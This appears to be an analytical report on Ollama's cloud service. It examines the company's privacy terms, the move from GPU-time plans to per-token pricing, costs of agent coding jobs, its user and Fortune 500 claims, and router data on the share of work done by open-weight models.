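Promises like Ollama's are common. The *Desktop App Privacy Policy* (2026) of LM Studio, a rival desktop program, has similar terms for its cloud features. Such a promise is probably enough for most people writing code or summarising public documents. The greater danger with Ollama may be uploading a confidential file by accident. `gpt-oss:20b` runs on the user's machine, while `gpt-oss:20b-cloud` sends everything to a data centre, so someone who is signed in could pick the wrong name from a list without noticing. Users can prevent this by turning off the cloud features.

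### The plans of spring 2026

By spring 2026, Ollama offered three plans. The paid ones mainly gave users more time in the cloud, but also let them upload and share private models.

| | Free | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $0 | $20 a month, or $200 a year | $100 a month |
| Cloud usage | "Light" | 50 times Free | 5 times Pro |
| Cloud models running at once | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Suggested use | Chatting, trying out larger models | Coding, research | Several agents working continuously |

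Max cost five times as much as Pro and came with five times the usage, so heavy users got no bulk discount. They paid for higher limits and the ability to run more models at once, which matters to people running several agents in parallel. Ollama queued requests that exceeded the limit on simultaneous models and rejected new ones once the queue was full.

Each plan had two usage limits, one that reset every five hours and another that reset every seven days. Ollama measured usage mainly in GPU time, the time a request occupies a graphics processor. Larger models and longer answers used up the allowance faster. Short requests and prompts that began with text the server had already processed and cached used less.

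Charging by GPU time makes sense for Ollama because it tracks the company's costs closely. GPUs are probably the cloud's largest expense, and a request that occupies one for a minute costs the company about the same whether it produces 500 tokens or 5,000.

This was much less convenient for buyers. Ollama described Pro as 50 times Free and Max as 5 times Pro, but its pricing page did not give the Free allowance in hours or minutes. Customers could work out that Max offered 250 times as much as Free, but not how much work either plan would cover. They also couldn't easily predict how much GPU time a job would take. An agent might fix a bug in ten steps or take two hundred without making progress, and the same job would use more of the allowance on a larger model. Ollama labelled its cloud models from "low" to "extra high" usage, which helped customers choose a model but didn't help them budget.

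Ollama's replies include the time taken, as its *Usage* page explains, but this is a poor guide to the GPU time Ollama counts, because a large model may run on several GPUs at once and each GPU may also be serving other customers. Checking the remaining allowance was awkward too. *ollama-usage* (hrbrmstr, 2026) described a small program that read the figures with a saved browser cookie, because Ollama provided no API for them. Ollama did email customers when they reached 90 per cent of the limit.

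SiliconANGLE raised the forecasting problem in its report on the funding round, noting that rivals such as Together and Fireworks charged by the token. A business comparing Ollama with them could not easily tell which was cheaper.

In return, customers got a fixed bill. A runaway agent could use up the week's allowance, but it couldn't leave its owner owing hundreds of dollars. Ollama set no cap on tokens and told customers they would get more from their plans as chips and models became more efficient. The plans also seem to have been generous. A Pro subscriber, hrbrmstr, wrote in April that the plan allowed a lot of use and that it was unclear how Ollama could serve such large models so cheaply. This is one person's experience, but it raises the question of whether the $20 covered the company's costs.

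### The change to per-token pricing

Ollama's spring pricing page said that customers would "soon" be able to buy extra usage by the token. The company later moved its Pro, Max and Team plans to per-token pricing, with some usage included in each, according to an Ollama headline reproduced on Observatoire IA Formation, a French university site. The headline comes after the July funding announcement in a list that runs to about 25 October 2026, so the change took place between those dates.

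Under per-token pricing, each model has one price per million tokens it reads and another, usually higher, per million it writes. Customers can look up the prices before starting, and Ollama's API reports both token counts with each reply. They don't know in advance how many steps an agent will take, but after a few similar jobs they can easily estimate the cost of the next one and compare it with what other hosts would charge.

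The change also shifts a risk from customers to Ollama. When Ollama charged for GPU time, a slow model used up more of a customer's allowance for the same answer. Under per-token pricing, Ollama receives the same amount however long the answer takes. If its servers are slow or half empty, it loses money. If its engineers make a model run twice as fast, it keeps the savings until competition forces it to lower its prices. Under the old plans, it had promised that customers would benefit from such improvements.

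Other companies also changed how they charge in 2026. According to Mozilla.ai's *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, GitHub began pushing subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, away from request-based billing on 1 June. For those who stayed on it, a request to Anthropic's Claude Opus would count as 27 ordinary requests instead of 3. Agents had made request-based billing hard to sustain because one request could now start hours of work.

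Flat subscriptions can be very expensive for the companies that sell them. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) describe the main AI companies' plans as heavily subsidised, though useful for attracting customers, in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had estimated in June that a subscriber on a $200 Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens at list prices. Those prices include a profit, so Anthropic's actual cost would be lower. Ollama has far less money than Anthropic to spend on such subsidies. But its GPU-time limits already protected it from the worst losses, so per-token pricing may have appealed mainly because it let Ollama sell extra usage at prices people understood.

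Whether subscribers gained or lost depends on how much usage each plan includes, and the headline doesn't give an amount. Chutes, another host, sells plans at $10 and $20 a month and lets subscribers use five times that amount at its normal token prices, according to the *Changelog* (2026) of TokenPlans, a site that tracks AI subscriptions, so a $20 plan would buy $100 worth of tokens. If Ollama's Pro plan included only $20 worth, subscribers would be doing little more than paying for their tokens in advance.

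Customers have limited protection if prices rise or the service goes offline. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company change its prices with "reasonable notice". They also provide the service "as is", with no guarantee that it will stay online, and cap Ollama's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For a Pro subscriber on monthly billing, that would be $240.

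### What a large coding job costs

Agents use far more input tokens than output tokens because they resend the whole transcript to the model at every step. An agent that takes 400 steps over several days, averaging 50,000 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens per step, would use 20 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The table shows what this would cost at the prices Ollama listed in October 2026, before any discount for cached text.

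| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $32.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.32 | $3.96 | $30.36 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | $0.10 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

The price of input matters most here. With GLM-5.3, input accounts for $28 of the $32.40. Nemotron 3 Ultra's output tokens cost about two thirds as much as GLM-5.3's, but the whole job costs less than a sixth as much because its input tokens are so much cheaper.

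The old usage labels still appeared beside these prices, but the labels and prices don't always match. Ollama rated DeepSeek V4 Pro "extra high" and GLM-5.3 "high", yet DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly cheaper per token. If the labels still reflect GPU time, people who mainly use DeepSeek V4 Pro may have gained more from the change than those who mainly use GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists what the two companies charged over the summer. At those prices, the same job would cost $125 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, nearly four times as much as with GLM-5.3. But OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent on 30 July, which lowered the cost of the job from $26 to $5.20. That is less than a sixth of the cost with GLM-5.3 and not much more than with GLM-5.3 Flash. The models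 differ in ability and may need different numbers of steps, so the model with the lowest token price is not always the cheapest for a given job.

The discount for cached text could change all of these figures. A host that can reuse its cache for repeated text has less work to do and can charge less. DeepSeek's own service does this, and paddo (2026), in *The Token Price Became a Timetable*, gives its prices for V4 Pro as of August. At busy times it charged $1.32 per million tokens of new input but only $0.044 for repeated input, one thirtieth as much. If 90 per cent of the agent's input were repeated, the cost would be:

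**(18 × $0.044) + (2 × $1.32) + (1 × $3.96) = $7.39**

Without the discount, the same job would cost $30.36. Ollama said in spring that its per-token prices would take caching into account, but its model list shows only one input price for each model. The size of the caching discount matters more to anyone running agents than a few cents' difference in the list price.

Ollama's prices closely follow those of the companies that make the models. It charges $1.40 and $4.40 for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to TokenPlans, Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, has the same list price for that model. Chutes charged $1.25 and $3.95 in September, about 10 per cent less. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Ollama's October price equals the peak price that DeepSeek introduced in August. Peak hours cover only 35 hours a week, during the Chinese working day, and DeepSeek charged half as much the rest of the time. Someone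 in New York working normal office hours could therefore have bought the same tokens from DeepSeek at half Ollama's price.

Ollama's cloud gives customers many developers' models through one account, mostly on computers in the United States, and lets them call those models from tools they already use. These are the main reasons to use it, rather than low prices. Many customers will pay a few extra dollars for this, but a company spending thousands of dollars a month has good reason to compare providers.

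Ollama has not published what it pays its hosting partners, so its profit on each token is unknown. Its large advantage over the companies that train models is that it gets the weights without paying for the training. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, looked at Kimi K3 because many hosts sell it, and suspected that most tokens are sold at sustainable prices. That seems plausible for hosts in general, but it doesn't show that Ollama makes money, because a small host may pay more for its GPUs and leave them idle more often.

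### Has the cloud really doubled every month?

In July, Morgan and Chiang wrote that the cloud had "more than doubled in token volume every month" on average. Nearly ten months had passed since the preview, and nine doublings would make the volume 512 times as large. A new service can grow this fast because almost any serious use is a huge increase on the first few weeks.

The company gave no starting volume, so the growth rate alone doesn't show how large the cloud business is. Suppose the cloud handled 1 billion tokens in its first month and grew 64-fold. At the average price in the GLM-5.3 example, about $1.54 per million tokens, the resulting 64 billion tokens would be worth about $99,000 a month. If it had started with 100 billion tokens, the same growth would bring the monthly total to about $9.9 million.

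"On average" is also consistent with a slowdown. If volume grew sixfold in the first month and by 20 per cent in each of the next three, the average monthly multiple would be 2.4, and the company could say volume had more than doubled every month on average. Yet total growth would be about tenfold, compared with sixteenfold for four doublings, and the latest growth would be only 20 per cent a month. Ollama may have calculated its average in a way that avoids this problem, but it didn't explain its method or publish the monthly figures.

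Token use can also grow faster than the number of customers. In January 2026 Ollama made it easy to use its models with coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A person who asks a chatbot a few questions might use several thousand tokens in a day, while the agent in the example above used 21 million on one job, so a modest number of people switching from chat to agents could account for much of the increase.

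The link with revenue was even weaker at the time of the announcement, because customers paid fixed monthly prices. A Pro subscriber who used twice as many tokens still paid $20 but cost Ollama more to serve. Rapid token growth was good evidence that people found the cloud useful, but it also raised Ollama's GPU costs. Since the change to per-token pricing, more usage can bring in more money, at least from customers who exceed their plan's allowance. A growth figure from 2027 would therefore be a better guide to the business than the July figure.

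### What Ollama has delivered since July

Of the founders' three promises in July, Ollama has made the least visible progress on "seamless hybrid inference". Users can choose a local model for one job and a cloud model for another, but they could already do that in September 2025. In a hybrid system, the software would divide the work itself, perhaps by having a small local model process a long document and send only the difficult parts to a larger one. None of the products Ollama headlined between July and late October does this, and its documentation from late 2026 still presents local and cloud models as separate options.

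Researchers have shown that such a system can work. In February 2025 Ollama publicised Minions, from the Stanford group that later made Secure Minions. Minions moved much of the computation onto the user's device by pairing small models there, such as Meta's Llama 3.2, with a large cloud model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is hard to turn into a reliable product because the software has to determine which parts of a job the small model can handle. Ollama also has mixed incentives now that it charges by the token, because each task that stays on the laptop saves it GPU time but reduces what it can charge for.

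Ollama has done better at adding important new models. By late October it had added Muse Glimmer, the first open model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Both have about 30 billion parameters and are meant to run on users' own hardware. It had also added Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection, which users access through the cloud and could try free for a limited time. It is not clear from these headlines whether Ollama supported each model on release day, as the founders promised. In November, Inkling 2 Mini reached Macs before PCs, so support still comes later for some users.

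Ollama has made the most progress on its promise to open the cloud to teams. Early in 2026, its pricing page listed team and enterprise plans as "coming soon". By late October, it had a Team plan with the same per-token pricing as Pro and Max. This could raise revenue a great deal, because a company that buys access for fifty programmers pays more than one enthusiast on a $20-a-month plan and is more likely to keep paying.

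Ollama has also added support for decision models and speech, which the July post did not mention. Decision models answer yes-or-no questions, pick from a list or give a score, with a probability for each option. A business could use one to sort incoming emails, a job that doesn't need a long written answer. Ollama offered these models for free at first, and later added Clef, a 27-billion-parameter decision model from the internet company Cloudflare that runs locally or in the cloud. For speech, it added Phonon, a model from Gradium that reads text aloud in five languages. Ollama says Phonon works over 100 times faster than real time on Apple's chips, so an hour of speech would take less than 36 seconds to generate.

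Two other releases connect Ollama to other companies' products. People can set up Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to use open models through Ollama, and agents running on computers rented from the hosting company Fly.io can call Ollama's cloud. Such agents often run unattended for hours, so they could become some of the cloud's heaviest users.

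## What do "8.9 million developers" and "85% of the Fortune 500" measure?

In its July post, Ollama wrote that it was "serving 8.9 million developers" but did not say what period the figure covers. The product is much bigger if that many people used it in the past month than if that many have tried it since 2023.

News outlets gave the 8.9 million figure different meanings. The Next Web reported 8.9 million developers a month and attributed the number to Ollama. SiliconANGLE wrote that more than 8.9 million had used the tool each month since its 2023 launch, which can't be literally true because the product was still growing. BetaKit's *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models*, the updated version of Scott's article, reports "nearly nine million customers" since launch, which sounds like a running total. "Customers" is also a strange word for users of a free program.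 The newest figure comes from Morgan's (2026) Fortune article of 19 November, *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*.

| Source | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, July blog post | 8.9 million developers | none given |
| Ollama's post on X | more than 9 million builders | "active" |
| The Next Web, July | 8.9 million developers | each month |
| SiliconANGLE, July | more than 8.9 million developers | each month since 2023 |
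| BetaKit, July | nearly 9 million customers | since 2023 |
| Morgan, November | about 10 million developers | every month |

The monthly reading is most likely, since Morgan used it under his own name. But none of these sources defines a developer or explains what counts as using Ollama. A monthly user could be someone who ran a model once or someone who runs a coding agent all day.

### How the count could go wrong

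Ollama can count the people who sign in to its cloud, but running models locally doesn't require an account. It would have to estimate the number of local users from indirect signs, such as downloads or the IP addresses and device details that its privacy policy says it may collect.

If Ollama counts devices, a programmer with a work laptop, a home desktop and a rented server is three users, while counting internet addresses would make one user of 200 programmers who share an office address. Automated servers can inflate the numbers much more. Many software teams set up a new machine for each test of their code and delete it afterwards. If each test installs Ollama, a team that runs 50 tests a day produces about 1,500 installs a month with no increase in the number of people using it.

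Offline users, by contrast, make the count too low. Someone who downloads a model and then disconnects the computer from the internet may use Ollama every day without the company knowing. Such people are probably rare, so overcounting seems the bigger problem, though Ollama may already remove some of the duplicates.

The word "developer" is loose too, because Ollama seems to apply it to everyone it counts. A person who uses Ollama's graphical chat window to summarise letters doesn't need to know how to program. Others use Ollama without realising it, through chat programs such as Open WebUI and AnythingLLM that can run on top of it.

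Morgan also wrote that Ollama's users process "trillions of tokens per day". Even 2 trillion would average 200,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million monthly users, which is a lot for anyone who isn't running agents. Ollama says it does not see what people send to local models, so it is unclear how it would count the tokens those models process. The figure may be an estimate or come from usage statistics that leave out the text.

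### Did Ollama really gain a million developers a week?

The Next Web reported that the number of monthly developers had doubled since January and that Ollama was adding close to a million installs a week. *8.9 Million AI Users* (Tunguz, 2026) made the much stronger claim that the number of developers was growing by nearly a million every week.

Both can't be right. Doubling to 8.9 million means a gain of 4.45 million, and January to early July is about 26 weeks:

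**4.45 million ÷ 26 weeks ≈ 170,000 developers a week**

Tunguz appears to have confused developers with installs. The summary attached to his post mentions "one million new installs each week", and a million new developers a week would have taken Ollama from zero to 8.9 million in about nine weeks. Morgan gave BetaKit a figure of 100,000 new users a week.

Morgan's November total is a check on these rates. The table shows how many developers Ollama would have had by 19 November, 19 weeks after the announcement, if each rate had continued.

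| Basis | Added per week | Total by 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz's claim about developers | 1,000,000 | 27.9 million |
| Doubling between January and July | 170,000 | 12.1 million |
| Morgan's figure in BetaKit | 100,000 | 10.8 million |
| Morgan's total in November | 58,000 | about 10 million |

Growth therefore seems to have slowed sharply. Doubling in six months is about 12 per cent a month, while going from 8.9 million to 10 million in a little over four months is less than 3 per cent. "About 10 million" is a round number, but even if the true figure was 10.5 million, Ollama added about 84,000 developers a week, about half the rate of the first half of the year. The company could also have changed how it counts. Still, the later figure is evidence that Ollama has not kept doubling every six months since the July announcement.

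Installs are a poor guide to growth because they include repeats and don't subtract people who leave. If Ollama continued to add a million installs a week, it had about 19 million between July and November, or 17 for each monthly developer it gained. Some of these would come from second computers, reinstallations, automated servers and perhaps updates, and others from people who tried Ollama and gave up. If 300,000 people started using it in a week and 240,000 stopped, the number of users would rise by only 60,000. Ollama has not published the share of new users who are still active a month later, which would help show how many installs came from people who gave up rather than from repeats.

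### What developer surveys found

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey independent of Ollama's own counts. Stack Overflow (2025) asked people who use or build AI agents which tools they had used in the past year for "AI agent orchestration or agent frameworks". Ollama came first with 51.1 per cent, ahead of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, with 32.9 per cent.

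Only 3,758 of the survey's roughly 49,000 participants answered that question. The 51.1 per cent is about 1,920 people, or 3.9 per cent of all participants. The true share of Ollama users in the sample was probably higher, because people who run local models without building agents had no reason to answer. Still, it would be badly wrong to quote the result as "half of developers use Ollama". Ollama also fits the question's category poorly, since it runs models and does not coordinate agents. Some respondents may have ticked it just because they recognised the name.

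In another part of the survey, Stack Overflow (2025) asked which of 20 newer technologies people had used regularly in the past year and which they wanted to use in the next. Ollama ranked fifth for interest, with 15.4 per cent of 21,329 respondents wanting to use it, including people who had never installed it. Among regular Ollama users, 59.9 per cent wanted to continue, compared with 58.9 per cent for Google's Gemini and 74.2 per cent for uv, a tool for installing Python software. About four in ten regular Ollama users did not say they wanted to keep using it, which fits the idea that many people try it and move on. The survey predates the better open models of 2026, so more users may stay now.

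The statistics site Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey. It also notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its main question about AI use, which makes the two years harder to compare.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarises answers from more than 30,000 people. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level as the most popular model providers, with Google a distant third, and the most popular coding agent was Claude Code, at 66 per cent. These results show that closed models remain popular among programmers, but they could undercount use of Ollama, because someone who runs Claude Code with an open-weight model through Ollama would still tick "Claude Code".

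Two other surveys, of open models in general, show how much the results depend on who answers. In a survey by the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers who were adding AI features to their software used open models. *The 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, puts the share at 45 per cent among more than 1,000 engineers who build with AI. Over 90 per cent of that group also used closed models. In SlashData's survey, only 51 per cent of those who used open models ran them in production, meaning in software that is in real use. If Ollama's users are similar, many of the 10 million are experimenting, or are using Ollama to test a product that will later run on something else.

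### Stars, downloads and integrations

Anyone can look up public counters such as GitHub stars. In October 2026, Ollama's website displayed 182,800 stars, which is a lot for any software project and shows that Ollama is well known among programmers. But giving a star takes one click, and few people remove theirs when they stop using a program, so the total keeps rising even if usage falls. Ollama also has only about one star for every 50 monthly developers it claims.

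Model downloads are closer to actual use. Ollama's website showed 26.8 million downloads for Google's Gemma 4, 13.7 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 3 million for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 4, one of 245 models on the site, had about 2.7 downloads for every monthly developer. One person may download several of its five sizes to find the one that suits their computer, and an automated server may download it every day.

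It is hard to believe that the 3 million downloads counted for Nemotron 3 Super represent 3 million people running it at home. The model has 120 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 68 GB at 4.5 bits each, which is more memory than most personal computers have. Companies' servers probably account for many of the downloads, and Ollama may also be counting people who selected the cloud version. The counters are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the number of users.

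Ollama and its investors also count integrations, the programs that can work with it. Tunguz gives "65,000 more" in the text of his post and 67,000 in its summary, and SiliconANGLE also reported 67,000. Nobody has published a list or said what qualifies. The total includes major products such as Claude Code and Codex, but a number this large must also include many small projects, some of them probably abandoned. The count doesn't measure how many people use these programs, but it suggests that programmers treat Ollama as a standard part to build on, which could make it harder to replace.

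### What "used by 85% of the Fortune 500" can mean

The Fortune 500 is Fortune magazine's list of the largest American companies by revenue, so 85 per cent of it is 425 companies. A company could "use" Ollama because one employee downloaded it without telling anyone, because a team built a product with it, or because the IT department put it on every computer and pays for the cloud. The July post did not specify which. In November, Morgan was more specific, writing that 85 per cent of these companies "have Ollama installed on desktops", though a company with Ollama on a single desktop would still count.

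In very large companies, a single installation is almost bound to happen once a tool is moderately popular. If each employee has the same small chance, *p*, of having Ollama, and a company has *n* employees, then:

**chance of at least one user = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose one employee in 10,000 has installed Ollama. The chance of at least one user would be about 86 per cent in a company with 20,000 employees and about 10 per cent in a company with 1,000. If all 500 companies had 20,000 employees, the 85 per cent claim would be true with only about 1,000 users among 10 million employees. Real users tend to cluster, because colleagues recommend tools to each other. The true number is very likely far above 1,000, but the 85 per cent figure can't show that.

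The best outside evidence comes from Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic. It recognises Ollama by the User-Agent, a short label that a program attaches to its web requests. In May 2025, Netskope found Ollama in 33 per cent of organisations, compared with 0.9 per cent for LM Studio and 0.6 per cent for Ramalama, which also run models locally. This is good evidence that Ollama was far ahead of its rivals inside companies. It also makes the 85 per cent claim believable, because Fortune 500 companies are unusually large and Ollama had another year to spread.

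Netskope's report also shows that an activity can be common across organisations even when few people in each one do it. In 67 per cent of organisations, somebody was downloading files from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, but on average only 0.3 per cent of the people in an organisation did so. Netskope includes Ollama in what it calls "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without their IT department's knowledge or approval. Some of the 425 companies in Ollama's figure may therefore not know that their employees use Ollama.

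Other AI companies make similar claims. In *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026), Fabian Hedin, co-founder of Lovable, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, said two thirds of the Fortune 500 use it, often after staff found it themselves. He also said Lovable's revenue had reached $600 million, which shows that people were paying for it, while Ollama's 85 per cent figure came without a count of paying companies.

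The specific examples are hard to check because Tunguz and Morgan don't name the organisations, and none has publicly confirmed the accounts. Tunguz mentions Ollama at a power plant in Finland, a space agency in the United States, a particle accelerator and the finance chief's office of a public company. Only the last could plausibly belong to the Fortune 500. Morgan describes two customers, a fintech company and "a large consumer AI company". He says the fintech company sent most of its engineering work to open models for two weeks and immediately saved 30 per cent on tokens, which is a much more serious use than downloading the software and forgetting about it.

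## Will open models do most of the world's AI work, as the investors expect?

Benchmark's Peter Fenton expects open-weight models to generate "the supermajority of tokens" within 18 to 24 months, according to The Next Web. Counting from July 2026, that is between January and July 2028. He did not define a supermajority, though in American politics it usually means at least 60 per cent or two thirds of the votes. He also didn't specify which tokens he meant, and whether he is right depends heavily on that.

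Fenton's firm, Benchmark, owns shares in Ollama, so it benefits if other people believe the forecast, even before anyone can check it. But he told TechCrunch that open versus closed is "not an either/or", and that companies with heavy inference bills will move to open models and use closed ones, such as Anthropic's, only as needed.

He argues that open models became good enough to power agents around January 2026. Agents use far more tokens than chat does, he says, so companies that rely on them face large bills. He argues that those companies switch to cheaper models, most of which are open, and keep closed models for the hardest work.

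### Are open models good enough for agents?

Morgan dates the turning point to around January, and test scores broadly support him. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 27 January, scores 148.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released two months earlier, scores 149.9. The difference is well within the margin of error.

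In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested open and closed models on programming, research and office work. They consider Opus 4.5 a useful yardstick because, they write, most AI experts see it as the start of the agent era. Kimi K2.6 was the first open model to outscore Opus 4.5 in their tests, 4.8 months after Opus came out. That puts the turning point in April rather than January, which makes little difference to a forecast about 2028.

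Cloutier and colleagues also found that open models are catching up faster. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began the previous era in 2024, and about half as long to match Opus 4.5. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap had not narrowed. Both results can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match one fixed model, and by then the closed developers had released better ones. During this era, Anthropic and OpenAI between them released a new model every 51 days on average.

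The size of the lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Open models did noticeably worse on the private tests. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber security, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

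| What was tested | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (LessWrong post) | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber security (UK AI Security Institute, August 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber security (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI, September 2026) | about 7 months |

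Even a lag of eight months matters mainly for work that no model could do until recently. If a closed model could already do a company's routine coding well enough last spring, an open model can probably do it now, and the company gains little from paying for a better one.

### How agents increased the demand for tokens

Much of the evidence on demand comes from routers, services that let developers reach many companies' models through one account. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a router called AI Gateway and has published monthly reports on its traffic since May 2026. Agents accounted for 59 per cent of the gateway's tokens, double their share six months earlier, according to Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*, a summary of the first report. Requests in which a model used a tool took 2.6 times as many tokens as ordinary chat requests.

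On OpenRouter, a larger service, programming rose from 11 per cent of tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Dataconomy. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, about 29 times the 7.18 trillion it handled in a similar week a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight*.

Newer models can also use more tokens per request because developers build them for longer jobs. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, used about twelve times as many per request as Kimi K2.5, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). This part of Fenton's argument is hard to dispute, but it also means that a token count increasingly reflects how companies run their agents. A million people asking a closed chatbot for recipes may use fewer tokens than a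 few thousand agents fixing software.

### Do large bills push companies towards open models?

Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that an unnamed company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. It also reports that Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days. The first claim can't be checked without the company's name, but even a much smaller bill would make a finance department look for savings.

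Open models usually offer lower prices. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's catalogue, compared the list prices of 152 open and 206 closed models in November. It combined each model's input and output prices in a ratio of three to one. The median price was $0.352 per million tokens for open models and $1.975 for closed ones, or 5.6 times as much. Because the catalogue is a sample, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.75 to 9.05. The analysis found no clear sign that the gap had widened or narrowed since 2023.

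The comparison doesn't adjust for quality, and it weights all models equally, regardless of how much they are used. Still, a company that can save four fifths of its bill has a good reason to try open models.

Vercel's figures for July show that companies respond to price. The average price per token fell 13.6 per cent that month, entirely because customers chose cheaper models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models.

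However, they did not always choose open models. GPT-5-Nano, a small closed model that cost about a sixth of Vercel's average price, accounted for 85 per cent of the extra tokens that OpenAI's models processed in July. GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price was cut in July, was the second most used model in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) in early September, with 12.9 trillion tokens. High bills therefore push companies towards cheap models, which can include closed ones from OpenAI.

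A quarter of the teams reduced their price per token by more than 30 per cent in July, but another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more. Many of the teams that paid more had switched from very cheap models to better ones.

### What do companies still use closed models for?

Vercel's data show that coding agents are its largest use by tokens. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens, while Anthropic collected more than 80 per cent of the spending on coding. Customers apparently gave DeepSeek the bulk work and paid Anthropic much more for jobs where mistakes have worse consequences.

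This is close to what Fenton described, and surveys show a similar pattern. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, includes a survey by SlashData. Half of the respondents used both open and closed models, 29 per cent used only open ones and 21 per cent only closed ones. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent named the cost of computing and 23 per cent the difficulty of deployment, while only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

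Closed models keep an advantage in some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 41. Mozilla warns that companies selling the models ran most of the tests in its comparison. But Cloutier and colleagues, whose tests put Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5, say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

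Open models are starting to take on work that closed models used to dominate. Vercel calls Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the first open models to do a meaningful share of that work. Customers bought them on Vercel's service even though they cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

### Have open models already won on the routers?

Fenton's forecast seems to have come true already on the routers. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open models processed 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens in June, up from 11 per cent in April. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts the August figure at 56 per cent, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported more than 70 per cent by 19 October.

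| Vercel's data for 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Reported in October | over 70% | no figure |

Vercel's method probably slightly understates open models' token shares. In its reports on June and July, it counted only four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. That leaves out open models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For spending, Vercel multiplies each customer's usage by the developer's list price, so the result differs from what customers paid.

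A few heavy users can easily raise open models' share of tokens even if most customers haven't switched to them. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production.

Open models' share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter has risen similarly. Tunguz (2025) wrote in December that the share had held steady at 22 to 25 per cent over the previous year, apart from a brief peak of 35 per cent. In a later post, he put it at 69.1 per cent of the tokens from models he could label open or closed. Free offers account for some of this. In early September, two of OpenRouter's ten most used models were free versions of open ones, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and MiniMax M3. Together they processed about 7 trillion of the top ten's 80 trillion tokens.

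### Why a router's traffic is not the world's

Developers use routers to compare models and switch between them easily. Someone who is happy with Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Routers therefore attract the customers most likely to switch for a lower price. OpenRouter's totals also leave out everything people buy directly from model developers and the use of consumer apps, which is enormous for ChatGPT alone.

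In February 2026, OpenRouter handled only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology podcast. Suppose the figure is 2 per cent and open models process 70 per cent of those tokens, but only 20 per cent of all others. Their share of the world total would be:

**(0.02 × 70%) + (0.98 × 20%) = 21%**

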